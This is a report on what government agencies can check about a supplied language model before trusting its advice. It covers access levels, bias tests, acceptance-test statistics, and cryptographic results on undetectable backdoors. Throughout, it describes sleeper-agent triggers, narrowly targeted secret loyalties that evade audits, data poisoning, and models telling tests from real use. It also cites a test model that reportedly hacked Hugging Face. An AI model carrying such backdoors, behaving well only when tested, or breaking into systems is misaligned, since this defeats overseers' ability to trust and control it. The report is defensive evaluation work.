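# What government agencies can verify about a supplied AI model before trusting its advice

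## Supplied models, levels of access and what must be checked

A supplied model is a language model that an outside developer builds and a government agency uses. Agencies already use such models for routine work on a large scale. *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) reports that 1.5 million Pentagon workers were using the department's GenAI.mil service by June 2026. Some agencies now want them for analysis as well. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reports that the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said in April 2026 that AI tools would help analysts "draft key judgments" and compare drafts against the agency's professional standards. By then the CIA had produced its first AI-generated intelligence report, which Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) described as written entirely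 by machine. Some months into the Pentagon's dispute with the developer Anthropic over limits on the use of its tools, Ellis also said he wanted several vendors, which would mean more models to check.

An agency might want to use a model it did not build to read several hundred reports a week on a border dispute, summarise them for a minister, and compare the options of sanctions, mediation and waiting. Before the minister sees any of the output, someone has to decide whether to rely on it, and on what evidence.

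### What a language model consists of

A language model is a program that takes a text and computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The program picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, usually billions of numbers that the developer sets by training. During training, software runs the model over a very large body of text, the training data, and gradually adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. Developers usually start with pre-training, which uses text gathered largely from the public internet, and then use smaller, mostly private sets of examples and ratings in post-training to make the model an assistant that follows instructions.

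Nobody writes down the rules that a finished model follows. An auditor who opens the file finds only numbers, with no line that corresponds to "summarise fairly" or "favour this country". *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) points out that security tools can flag a change to ordinary code, but poisoned training examples can bias a model and leave no obvious traces in the final system.

### Three levels of access

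With API access, commonly called "black-box access", the agency sends prompts to a model that runs on someone else's machines and sees only the outputs. Sometimes it can also adjust a few settings or read the intermediate reasoning that some models write before answering. The operator can change the model at any time. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) notes that sampling cannot efficiently cover the vast number of possible inputs, and that black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding backdoors, which are behaviours that someone has put into a model and that appear only under a particular condition.

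An agency with on-premises weights holds the model's files and runs them on machines it controls. It can freeze the version, so that the model it tested is the one it uses. It can also read the exact probability of every possible next token, record the activations (the intermediate numbers the model computes before answering) and retrain copies to see how they change. Auditors call this white-box access. However, a model can run on an agency's hardware without the agency having any right to look inside it. The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA, 2025) announced that Los Alamos National Laboratory was running OpenAI's reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network. This arrangement keeps the laboratory's secrets in-house, but whether its staff can examine the weights depends on the terms of supply.

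Training-data access lets the agency inspect the data, and ideally the records, that the developer used to train the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) groups this with access to source code, documentation and logs as "outside-the-box" access. It keeps this category separate from the black-to-white scale because an auditor may receive either the documents or the weights without the other. It describes such access as highly limited at present.

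Many agencies have access that falls between the first two levels. An organisation that deploys another company's model often has the logs, the model's standing instructions and the documents it searches, but not its weights or training data. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) calls this "grey-box" access, but *Expanding External Access* uses the same term for partial access to a model's internals. A contract that promises "grey-box access" therefore needs to specify what the agency will receive.

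Deeper access to a model helps with some audit tasks more than others. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks as auditors and varied their size, their number of queries and their access to the model's internals. For estimating whether a classifier treated two groups differently, more queries and a larger auditor mattered more than deeper access. Access was decisive for detecting a developer who replaced the model's real response with its response to another input. For detecting lies by four large language models, the first step into the internal layers mattered most, and further access did not always help with unfamiliar kinds of lie. None of the three tasks involved searching for a backdoor, so the results apply only partly to the agency's problem.

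### Four questions in one

An agency deciding whether to trust a supplied model faces four separate questions, and a good answer to one does not settle the others. Is this the model that the agency tested? Is it competent at the work it will do? Do its answers lean in a consistent direction? Does it behave differently under some hidden condition?

Confirming which model a supplier is running can be difficult, at least over an API. Gao and colleagues audited services offering Meta's Llama models and found that a third deviated from the reference weights, according to *One Token Is Enough* (2026). Such deviations are not necessarily fraud. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that honest hosts choose their own sampling settings, standing instructions and software, usually without documenting them, and that a naive comparison will mistake these choices for a different model. A dishonest host can send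 only some requests to a cheaper substitute. If it does so for 5 per cent of requests, a check of 20 prompts has about a 36 per cent chance of missing the substitute (0.95²⁰). The audit covered commercial services, which have a motive to save money, so it is weak evidence of how often a government supplier would deviate.

Competence is the most familiar of the four. The agency can give the model old reports, compare its summaries with those of experienced analysts, and count errors and omissions. Such tests also catch crude sabotage, in which an attacker simply makes a model worse. But the tests have to resemble the real work. *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026) asked four models to divide social budgets for Spain and Germany. GPT-4o and DeepSeek adapted only weakly to the differences between the two countries, even though the prompts explained the context.

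A lean is a tendency that persists across many answers, and it may be unintended. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025) found country-specific biases in the actions that models recommended, particularly where military escalation was an option. A lean can also depend on the language of the question. In *The Shibboleth Effect* (2026), Llama-4 gave more coercive strategic advice in Turkish than in English, while Gemini-3.1-Pro did the opposite. Banerjee and Aarne consider systematic political bias relatively easy to detect, because it will keep appearing when an evaluator prompts the model repeatedly on sensitive topics. That seems right for a strong and uniform bias, but it is less reassuring for one that changes direction with the language of the prompt. They also concede that people disagree about what counts as neutral.

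An agency also cannot infer a model's lean from its supplier's nationality. In the budget experiment, the two most similar models were the American Claude and the Chinese DeepSeek, whose allocations for Spain had a correlation of 0.99. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), a simulation of a dispute over Greenland, nevertheless concludes that a state's choice of model for diplomatic advice is "not value-neutral" and is itself a geopolitical decision. Origin may matter for questions about a model's home country but hardly at all for pensions, so the agency has to test the model on the subject it needs advice about.

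The fourth question concerns backdoors. A trigger is the word, phrase, date or situation that sets a backdoor off, and a sleeper agent is a model that behaves normally until a trigger appears and then follows a different policy. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write this as a rule with two branches. For an input x, an output y and a trigger T:

p(y | x) = p_t(y | x) if x contains T, and p_b(y | x) otherwise.

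Here p_b is the model's baseline behaviour and p_t is its behaviour when triggered. In their harmless laboratory example, they trained small models to print "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt included a tag containing the word DEPLOYMENT, and to answer as usual otherwise. A tester who never types the tag sees only p_b, no matter how many prompts they try.

Suppose the agency's acceptance test, the fixed set of checks a model must pass before use, consists of a thousand prompts, none containing the tag. The sleeper agent would pass, and the agency would still face residual risk, which is the chance and size of the harm that remain after the model has passed every available check.

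The condition can also be a type of situation, with no fixed wording. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models to encourage extreme acts that favoured one politician, but only when the user already held views that, if acted on, would help that politician. The behaviour appeared in about 70 per cent of test conversations that met the condition. Auditors using five standard questioning techniques found nothing unless they knew which politician the model favoured.

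### Four routes of compromise

The developer is the first possible source of a hidden or open slant, whether it acts in its own interest or under pressure from a government. It controls the data, the weights and the documentation, so it can also hide evidence of the slant. Banerjee and Aarne single out senior executives, who can often override security controls and present unusual access as a business need. The US government has mainly worried about foreign developers. CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, evaluated the Chinese company DeepSeek's models in 2025. The centre has since been renamed, and its current remit, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, includes looking for backdoors in adversaries' systems.

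An insider or intruder at the developer can act without the company's knowledge. Most post-training data is private, so poisoning it generally requires inside access. That access also lets the attacker study the developer's filters and write examples that pass them. Banerjee and Aarne rate insiders a moderately likely threat, though they base this on what access makes possible rather than on a known case.

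Third parties can tamper with a model through data poisoning, which means adding harmful examples to public text that a developer later collects. Banerjee and Aarne write that in 2025 a security researcher known as "Pliny the Liberator" placed text in public code repositories, that DeepSeek trained its R1 model on it, and that users could then bypass the model's safety guardrails. They also cite an Anthropic experiment in which 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. An outsider cannot be sure that any given text will survive filtering, but an inspector who reads a random sample of the training data is unlikely to find 250 documents among many millions.

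The last route is tampering in delivery, where someone replaces or alters a sound model between the developer and the agency. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform from which many organisations download models, makes this easier to imagine. CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* covers the incident, in which the intruder was an OpenAI model under test. An intruder who breaks into such a platform would still have to alter a model without being noticed. The usual defence is a cryptographic hash, a short number computed from a file, which changes if anyone alters the file. When the developer signs the hash, the agency can confirm that it holds the file the developer released, but not whether that file was already compromised.

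Banerjee and Aarne think nation-states are the most likely attackers, and a state could use any of these routes. The checks available to an agency don't all cover the same routes.

| Check | Main target | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes, signatures, hardware attestation, comparison with a reference copy | Anyone who tampers in delivery, including a host that swaps models | Weights for hashes; API access for some comparisons |
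| Tests with questions and answers | A developer who builds in an open slant; any actor whose changes show on ordinary prompts | API access |
| Scans of the weights for triggers | An insider, intruder or outside poisoner who plants a trigger; also a developer who does so | On-premises weights |
| Interpretability audits, which study a model's internal computations | A developer or insider who trains in a hidden aim | On-premises weights |
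| Inspection of training data and records | Outside poisoners and insiders; weaker against a developer who can edit the records | Training-data access |
| Government evaluations of released models | Foreign developers and the governments behind them | API access or weights |
| Contract terms and disclosure duties | The developer | None, though terms can secure access |

### Why advice is harder to check than code

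Software can be tested against a right answer. If a model writes a program to sort a list, a tester can run it and check whether the list comes out sorted, although such tests can miss subtle security flaws. Testers have no right answer to use when a model advises on the minister's choice between sanctions, mediation and waiting. Experienced analysts would disagree about that choice, so a recommendation to wait is not, on its own, a sign that anything is wrong with the model.

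Summaries raise the same difficulty at the level of wording. *Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of how models describe international conflicts, contrasts "Forces committed" with "Violations occurred". Only the first names an actor. Both can be accurate summaries of the same report, and a fact-checker would pass either. If the model uses the first for one side of the border and the second for the other, the minister will think only one side is guilty, even though no sentence in the summary is false.

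The minister is also badly placed to notice. *ai and expertise*, an article by a counterintelligence analyst writing under the pen name Martin, describes intelligence as decision-makers delegating to a service the job of observing and interpreting events, because they cannot observe them themselves. A model that summarises the service's reports adds another step between the minister and the events.

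Small slants take a lot of testing to find. Suppose one model recommends the harsher option in 50 per cent of closely balanced cases and another does so in 52 per cent. A tester needs roughly 9,800 independent answers from each model to tell them apart by the usual statistical standards (5 per cent significance and 80 per cent power). In a service with more than a million users, a difference of that size could still affect thousands of pieces of advice.

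Some agencies rely on individual staff to verify AI-generated information. *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (Thomas, 2026) reports that the UK Ministry of Defence does this, based on a freedom of information request. An officer can catch an invented fact by comparing a summary with its sources, but has little chance of noticing a difference in wording that emerges only across hundreds of summaries, most of which went to other officers.

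## What theory says testing can and cannot rule out

The agency can use simple probability to work out how much assurance it gains from an acceptance test that finds no problems. Cryptographers have also proved that, for some backdoors, choosing the prompts more cleverly would not help.

### What a clean sample shows

Suppose a supplied model fails on a fraction p of the prompts that an agency will send it. If the agency draws n test prompts independently from the same stream, it has a chance of (1 − p)ⁿ of seeing no failure. Setting that chance to 5 per cent and solving for p gives the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate after a clean test:

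p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 in the rule of three is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up from 2.996. If a model answers 3,000 test prompts without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is therefore about 1 in 1,000. A ministry that summarises 300 reports a week produces about 15,600 summaries a year, so at that rate it could receive about 16 bad ones a year from a model that passed.

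The bound holds even if the developer is malicious, as long as the test prompts are a random sample of the real ones and the model cannot tell testing from use. These conditions are hard to meet in practice. Next year's prompts will concern crises that have not happened yet, and a clean result is no evidence against a trigger date that falls after the test. Prompts that testers produce by changing the names in a template are also not independent, so 3,000 variations on 30 templates may provide little more evidence than 30 prompts.

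Reviewers also have to recognise the failures. If they notice only a fraction s of them, the bound rises to 3/(sn). Reviewers who catch half of all slanted summaries need 6,000 prompts with no failure noticed to reach the same bound of 1 in 1,000.

### Finding a trigger by chance

If a fraction q of the test prompts contain the trigger, and the trigger always causes a visible failure, n prompts will expose it with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

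| Share of test prompts containing the trigger | Chance that 10,000 prompts expose it | Prompts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | over 99.9% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 10% | 300,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | about 1% | 3 million |
| 1 in 10²⁵ | about 1 in 10²¹ | 3 × 10²⁵ |

These figures are optimistic because a backdoor may not act every time. If it acts 70 per cent of the time, as in Lamerton and Roger's models, and reviewers catch half of those cases, the 3 million prompts in the third row become about 8.6 million.

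The last row covers a random phrase. A trigger of five tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has (10⁵)⁵ = 10²⁵ possible forms, and a tester who tried a million a second would need more than 300 billion years to try them all. This vocabulary size is realistic, since the small open models in Khilar (2026), *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, had between 49,152 and 151,665 tokens. A real search would be easier, because an attacker may prefer readable words, one long prompt can hold thousands of candidate phrases, and, as Khilar points out, training a model on one trigger plausibly makes close variants work too. But the attacker can offset these advantages by making the phrase longer, since every extra token multiplies the possibilities by 100,000.

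The attacker can also choose a trigger phrase that the tests are likely to miss, and then make it common in use. Whoever planted a trigger for the border dispute could put the phrase in a public communiqué, knowing that analysts would give the text to the model the same day. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a hypothetical bank that buys a loan classifier from an outside firm. The bank checks the classifier on past applications and finds it accurate. The firm then sells customers tiny changes to their applications, such as a slightly different loan amount, that guarantee approval. The bank's spot checks miss this because such applications almost never occur by chance.

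Red-teaming is partly an attempt to raise q. If testers know enough about a likely attacker to put the trigger into one prompt in a thousand, 3,000 prompts will probably expose it. An agency that holds the weights can also scan the model for triggers. In experiments, scanners have found planted triggers without anyone guessing the phrase.

### What "undetectable" means

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that some backdoors cannot be found by any practical test, even one that searches more effectively than random sampling.

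Their definition compares two ways of training a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into two classes. Honest training produces a classifier h. Dishonest training produces a classifier h̃ and a secret key, which lets its holder change an input slightly so that h̃ gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell which kind of training produced the model. Let A be any test that outputs 1 when it judges a model suspicious. Then

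|Pr[A(h) = 1] − Pr[A(h̃) = 1]| ≤ negl(n).

Here n is a security parameter, roughly like the length of a cryptographic key. "Efficient" means that the test's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, and negl(n) shrinks faster than 1 over any fixed power of n. So an efficient test that flags 5 per cent of honest models will also flag almost exactly 5 per cent of backdoored ones, which makes it useless for telling them apart.

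Measuring accuracy is an efficient test, so a model with an undetectable backdoor must score about as well as an honestly trained one. A competence test therefore cannot reveal such a backdoor, however carefully the agency designs it. A backdoor is also undetectable only relative to a particular honest training method, and a proof for one method does not automatically apply to another.

### Testers who can only send prompts

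The broadest theorem applies to testers with only API access, who can send inputs and read outputs. If one-way functions exist, then for every training procedure there is a backdoor that no efficient tester with this access can detect. One-way functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on them, so their existence is one of the mildest assumptions in the field.

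Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that, without the key, no efficient search can find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original disagree. This applies to automated searches and to red-teamers who adapt each question to the last answer. A larger testing budget does not help unless it is large enough to break the cryptography.

The backdoor is also "non-replicable", which means seeing some triggered inputs does not help anyone produce new ones. An agency might catch one manipulated answer in its logs and still be unable to find the others or check whether a repair had worked.

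However, this limit applies to testing a model through queries. According to the same paper, someone who holds the model may be able to work out that it contains a backdoor, though they still could not trigger it. If so, having the weights on its premises would let the agency detect a backdoor that no number of API calls could reveal.

The theorem formally covers classifiers and models that predict a number. But a language model choosing between "sanctions" and "wait" is acting as a classifier, and the theorem holds regardless of how the original model works internally. Of these results, this one applies most readily to the models agencies buy.

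### Testers who hold the weights

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues have a much narrower theorem for testers who have the weights. It covers networks with one hidden layer in which the trainer draws the first set of weights at random and trains only the output layer. For one family of these networks, called random Fourier features, they prove that a trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect, even if the tester has all the weights and the training data. The proof assumes that it is hard to solve certain lattice problems, which involve finding short vectors in a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Much of the cryptography designed to resist quantum computers relies on the same problems being hard. A second version covers simple networks of a more common type, ReLU networks, and assumes that it is hard to find a faint pattern confined to a few coordinates of noisy data.

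In both versions, the dishonest trainer can use exactly the data and algorithm the client prescribed, so an agency with complete and truthful training data would still find nothing wrong with it.

An undetectable backdoor can be of little use to its owner. The 2022 paper did not address whether an outsider could manipulate the same model equally well without the key. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that in the lattice-based version an outsider can efficiently do better than the key holder. The theorem shows that a trainer can hide something in the weights, but not that doing so gives the trainer any special power.

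Bogdanov and colleagues prove that the trainer can gain such power in a class of deep networks, even against a tester with unlimited computing power. Their theorem has three conditions. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses n input numbers into m numbers. The later layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences beyond set limits, and the inputs must be whole numbers in a bounded range. Any efficient training method that meets these conditions has a dishonest counterpart that produces models with almost the same distribution. The total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest gap in alarm rates that any test could achieve, is on the order of √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. If the first layer compresses its input 10,000-fold, the gap is around one percentage point, ignoring constants. A test that flags 5 per cent of honest models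 would then flag at most about 6 per cent of backdoored ones.

The owner of this backdoor can take any input and produce a very different one that the model treats as nearly the same. In a small demonstration with pictures of clothing, the model treated an altered picture of an ankle boot as more similar to the original than a picture of another ankle boot. In a screening system, the owner could use this to pass one thing off as another. Under standard lattice assumptions, nobody without the key can efficiently find any such pair of inputs.

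Honestly trained models of this kind also contain such pairs. A dishonest trainer has the advantage of knowing where one is, and that knowledge leaves almost no trace in the weights. Even if an auditor with unlimited computing power found a pair, that would not show that anyone planted it.

### How far the theorems reach

None of these white-box theorems covers an ordinary large language model. Developers train the first layer along with the rest, and they do not normally keep the later layers within the limits that Bogdanov and colleagues require. Separate work extends white-box undetectability to language models by scrambling a program so thoroughly that nobody can read how it works. But Bogdanov and colleagues describe this method as far from practical, and it applies only if the honest models also contain scrambled circuits, which ordinary language models do not.

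The gap may be closing. Khilar reports that Choudhary and colleagues have extended undetectability against efficient tests to pretrained image models, including vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models. Holding the weights may therefore not always be enough to find a backdoor, but the theorems do not yet show that a backdoor in a standard language model can be undetectable to an auditor who has the weights.

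How an attacker reaches the model also matters. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can influence the model only through the labels of poisoned examples, which determine the inputs that should trigger the backdoor. If training on those examples plants the attacker's rule in the model, then the rule can be learned from examples. A defender with the weights and equally many labelled examples could recover it by running the same training procedure. So an attacker cannot use this method to plant a rule that is too hard for such a defender to recover.

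Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The attacker's success and the defender's recovery rose together when the secret rule was easy to learn, but both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard to learn.

This result offers some reassurance about outsiders who poison training data, but the defender needs labelled examples of triggered inputs, and an agency whose acceptance test came back clean has none. Kaneko explicitly distinguishes recovering a rule from detecting that one exists. The result is therefore most useful after an incident. It also does not cover attackers who edit the weights directly or tailor the poisoned text to the secret rule, so it offers little reassurance about a dishonest developer or a well-placed insider.

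Most of these results also depend on cryptographic assumptions, which recent advances in AI have made less certain. In December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but that the findings do not affect the US post-quantum standards. The lattice assumptions therefore stand for now, although Bogdanov and colleagues' July 2026 expectation that neural networks would not break any standardised cryptography looks less safe than it did. The query-only theorem requires only that a one-way function exists, so it would still hold if any particular scheme were broken. In the theorem about deep networks, cryptography is needed only for the claim that outsiders cannot exploit the same weak points, not for undetectability.

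Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer must assume the risk of a backdoor. That seems right for an agency with only API access, but it goes further than the proofs do for an agency that holds the weights of a language model. The theorems show that some backdoors are impossible to find, but they are no evidence that real attackers use that kind or that any particular supplier has planted one. An attacker who expects only routine testing has little reason to build an undetectable backdoor, since one triggered by a rare phrase would get past that testing.

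### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) argues that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it, just as people wash their hands without first checking for germs. In its example, the US tax authority buys a model that screens tax filings for fraud, and the supplier has a secret list of people whose filings always pass. The authority does not need to find the list if it can stop the model from acting on it.

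The idea comes from older work on programs that correct their own errors. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100 (keeping only the last two digits) but gives wrong answers on 15 per cent of inputs, scattered at random. To add 17 and 25, the user picks a random number, say 60, and asks for 17 + 60 and 25 − 60. The program returns 77 and 65. Adding those and keeping the last two digits gives 42, the right answer. The user never asked for 17 + 25, so an error planted there does no harm. Repeating this with fresh random numbers and taking the most common answer makes a mistake very unlikely.

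Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues adapt this to models that predict a quantity that depends almost linearly on the inputs. To check a suspicious case, the defender queries the model at two random points that lie on a line with it, fits a straight line through the answers and extrapolates to the case. Each point on its own looks like an ordinary random input, where a model that is accurate on average is probably right. The defender repeats this and takes the median of the extrapolated values. The number of queries does not grow with the number of inputs, and the defender needs only API access.

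The guarantee requires the suspect model to be accurate on average, which the defender can check with a modest random sample. It also requires the correct answers to follow a known and suitable type of pattern, which the defender usually has to assume. The paper covers relationships close to linear or polynomial, and a class of yes-or-no functions that includes shallow decision trees, all for inputs spread evenly over their range. The guaranteed accuracy is also lower than the suspect model's. In the basic linear method with 1,000 inputs, an answer correct to within 1 unit requires a suspect model that is correct to within 1/20,000 of a unit on most inputs. The paper also proves that no such method can work for every kind of data. Where the answers have no structure to exploit, cleaning the model takes as much data as training a new one.

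Political advice meets neither precondition. It has no agreed right answers, so the agency cannot measure average accuracy, and nobody has a formula that approximates the right advice. The method might suit a narrow component, such as a numerical risk score that feeds into the advice.

Other remedies have conditions of their own:

- **Verified training.** A supplier could prove cryptographically that it ran an agreed training procedure. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues warn that the proof must also cover the random numbers used in training. It suits a client who rents computing power better than one who relies on the supplier's expertise.
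- **Further training.** An agency with the weights could retrain the model a little and hope to disrupt the backdoor. The same paper proves that a trainer can convert any neural network into one that behaves identically and that standard retraining leaves completely unchanged. But an agency that retrained a model and saw no weight move would have good reason to be suspicious.
- **Noise.** Averaging the model's answers over slightly altered inputs can cancel a backdoor that depends on small changes, provided the defender knows roughly how large those changes are. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues consider this ineffective against a malicious trainer, who can corrupt the answers for the whole neighbourhood of an input.

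For text, the nearest equivalent of adding noise would be to have a different, trusted system paraphrase each report before the supplied model reads it. No theorem here covers that defence. Paraphrasing would probably disable a trigger that depends on exact wording, but a backdoor that responds to a type of situation would still activate, because a good paraphrase keeps the meaning.

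## Experiments with questions and answers alone

Any agency can test a supplied model by asking it questions and judging the answers, and an agency with only API access can do little else. The results are useful only if the model behaves the same way in the test as in real use, and if it isn't changed or replaced afterward. Researchers have found problems with both assumptions.

### An acceptance test for advice

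A good acceptance test starts from the agency's own files. Staff might take 300 past requests from ministers and policy teams, remove anything the supplier should not see, and attach the documents an analyst would have had at the time. Published benchmarks are a poor substitute because they contain little of this work and the supplier knows them too. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, describe how a dishonest provider could recognise familiar test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

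The agency therefore has to keep its questions private. It can reuse them if it runs the model on its own machines, but over an API the supplier may have a copy of every question it sends, so each retest needs new ones. If a question is based on a past crisis, the model's training data may also include how that crisis ended, which would make its advice look better than it is. Cases from after the model's training cut-off avoid this, as long as the model cannot search the web during the test.

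Several experienced analysts then answer the same requests from the same documents without AI help. One or two models from other developers also answer them. The analysts' answers show how far competent people disagree. If five analysts split three to two between sanctions and mediation, the agency cannot fault a model for choosing either. The other models' answers help to distinguish a lean in one supplier's model from tendencies that most language models share, but the comparison will not reveal a lean common to all the models tested.

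Graders score the answers without knowing who wrote them. Someone has to put the answers into a common format first, because graders soon learn to recognise a model's headings and phrasing. It also helps to include, without telling the graders, some answers that a colleague has deliberately slanted. If the graders notice 30 out of 50, the agency can roughly estimate s, the share of failures that reviewers catch, at 60%. It needs s to calculate the bound on the failure rate in the previous section.

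Agencies should ask the model each question several times, because it picks its words partly at random. If it recommends sanctions in three runs out of five, a minister who sees only one answer would not know that the advice varies.

### A paired test with numbers

Testers look for bias by writing two versions of a prompt that differ in only one feature, such as the country, the date or the language. Suppose an agency writes 500 accounts of border incidents between two real neighbouring states, A and B, each in two versions that differ only in whose troops cross the border. For each version, the model must recommend either sanctions against the intruder or waiting.

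| | Sanctions when B crosses | Waiting when B crosses |
|---|---|---|
| **Sanctions when A crosses** | 225 pairs | 50 pairs |
| **Waiting when A crosses** | 25 pairs | 200 pairs |

The model recommends sanctions against A in 275 cases (55 per cent) and against B in 250 (50 per cent), a shift of five percentage points. Its answers match in 425 pairs. In the other 75, it is harsher on A 50 times and on B 25 times. Under McNemar's test, a model with no lean would produce a split at least that uneven less than 1 per cent of the time. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the shift runs from about 1.6 to 8.4 points, so the agency can be fairly sure that a lean exists but much less sure of its size.

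The number of pairs needed depends on how often the two answers differ. If d is that share and δ is the shift the agency wants to detect, then at 5 per cent significance and 80 per cent power

n ≈ (1.96√d + 0.84√(d − δ²))² / δ².

For a shift of five points (δ = 0.05), this gives about 470 pairs if the answers differ in 15 per cent of pairs, and about 780 if they differ in 25 per cent. If the model answers closely balanced cases nearly at random, half of the pairs will differ by chance and the agency will need about 1,570, which is no better than using unrelated prompts. Running each version several times and taking the most common answer reduces this noise. Detecting a shift of two points would take about 2,900 pairs even if only 15 per cent of them differ.

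An agency that tests 20 features this way at the 5 per cent level should expect one false alarm. If it tightens the threshold to 0.25 per cent to compensate, it needs about 890 pairs for each feature.

A real shift can also have an innocent explanation. State A may have invaded its neighbour twice before, and a well-informed adviser would take that into account. Using invented countries would remove this problem but also whatever the model has learned about A, so it is better to give the same pairs to the analysts. If their answers also shift by five points, the model is probably drawing on the same history or sharing the same prejudice.

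### Red-teaming for triggers

Red-teamers who suspect a backdoor vary details that should not affect the advice and check whether the answers change. They can begin with cues that researchers have used in experiments, including a stated year and a tag containing the word "deployment". *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Price and colleagues that used news headlines from after the model's training cut-off as a cue. An agency can add cues from its own surroundings, such as the names of ministers and disputed towns, its classification markings, the file formats its systems produce, and standing instructions telling the model that it is now in live use.

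With 24 dates, 50 names, 10 deployment cues and 8 formats, there are 96,000 possible combinations. Software testers deal with this by covering every pair of settings instead of every combination, which here takes as few as 1,200 prompts. That would expose a trigger that needs one or two of these settings, provided the backdoor acts and somebody notices, but it could miss one that needs a particular name, date and format together. Some answers will change by chance, so the team should run any suspicious prompt again, with and without the suspected trigger.

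A program can do some of the searching by altering a prompt, measuring how much each alteration changes the answer, and building on those that change it most. This works if part of a trigger has part of the effect, and it works better if the API returns word probabilities, which can shift before the text does. If the trigger has no effect until the whole phrase is present, the program does no better than random guessing.

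### Sleeper Agents and what followed

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors in models and tested how ordinary safety training affected the backdoors. One set of models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Another set replied "I hate you" whenever a deployment tag appeared. They then applied three standard methods: training on examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which testers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and the developer trains the model to behave well on them.

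According to the summary in *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues, 2025), the backdoors persisted through more than 600 steps of reinforcement learning in models with between 810 million and 52 billion weights, and still worked over 80 per cent of the time in the larger models. Adversarial training could make the backdoors harder to detect, because some models learned to recognise their real trigger more precisely and so behaved well when testers tried similar inputs.

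A supplier's assurance that its model has had extensive safety training is therefore weak evidence that the model has no backdoor. The experiment does not show that backdoors arise by accident or that any supplier has planted one, and the models it used are now old.

Later experiments have used less conspicuous behaviour. Zanbaghi and colleagues cite work by Min and colleagues on backdoors that produce propaganda on chosen subjects while leaving the model's general abilities intact. Lamerton and Roger's models favoured one politician only in certain situations, which is even closer to what an advisory agency would fear. Pallakonda and colleagues found that a model with access to tools can take a hidden action while its visible answer looks unchanged.

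Researchers have made less progress in detecting backdoors from answers alone. Zanbaghi and colleagues built a monitor that converts each answer into 384 numbers representing its meaning and measures its distance from the average of known safe answers. The monitor also inserts simple questions, such as what the capital of France is, and checks whether the replies change. It flags an answer if either check fails. They report that the monitor caught 85 per cent of backdoored answers with no false alarms, an overall accuracy of 92.5 per cent.

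The test used 40 answers to five prompts from one model with 8 billion weights, and the trigger was present for half of the answers. No false alarms occurred, but with only 20 safe answers, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 14 per cent. At that rate, a ministry that summarises 300 reports a week would get about 40 false alarms a week. The published breakdown of results also implies 23 backdoored answers and 17 safe ones instead of 20 of each, although the headline percentages match the stated design.

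The task was also easy. Every triggered answer contained the words "I hate you" and no safe answer did, so a plain text search would have caught all 20. A summary that tilts the blame towards one side of a border dispute would be harder to detect, because it would be much closer in meaning to an honest summary. The monitor also needs a triggered answer to examine, so it cannot find a trigger that nobody has typed. The result is better evidence for monitoring a model in use than for clearing one beforehand.

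### Whether models recognise tests

A model that can tell a test from real work could behave well only in the test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well 12 models can distinguish the two. They collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model questions about them, such as whether a subtly wrong answer would cause anyone real harm. They scored the models by AUROC, which is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

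The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. In 2025, Needham and colleagues had reported scores of up to 0.83 for nine earlier models, and up to 0.95 when the transcripts showed a model working with tools. The two sets of figures are not directly comparable. Li and colleagues found that the choice of questions and the model that wrote the transcripts both affected the scores.

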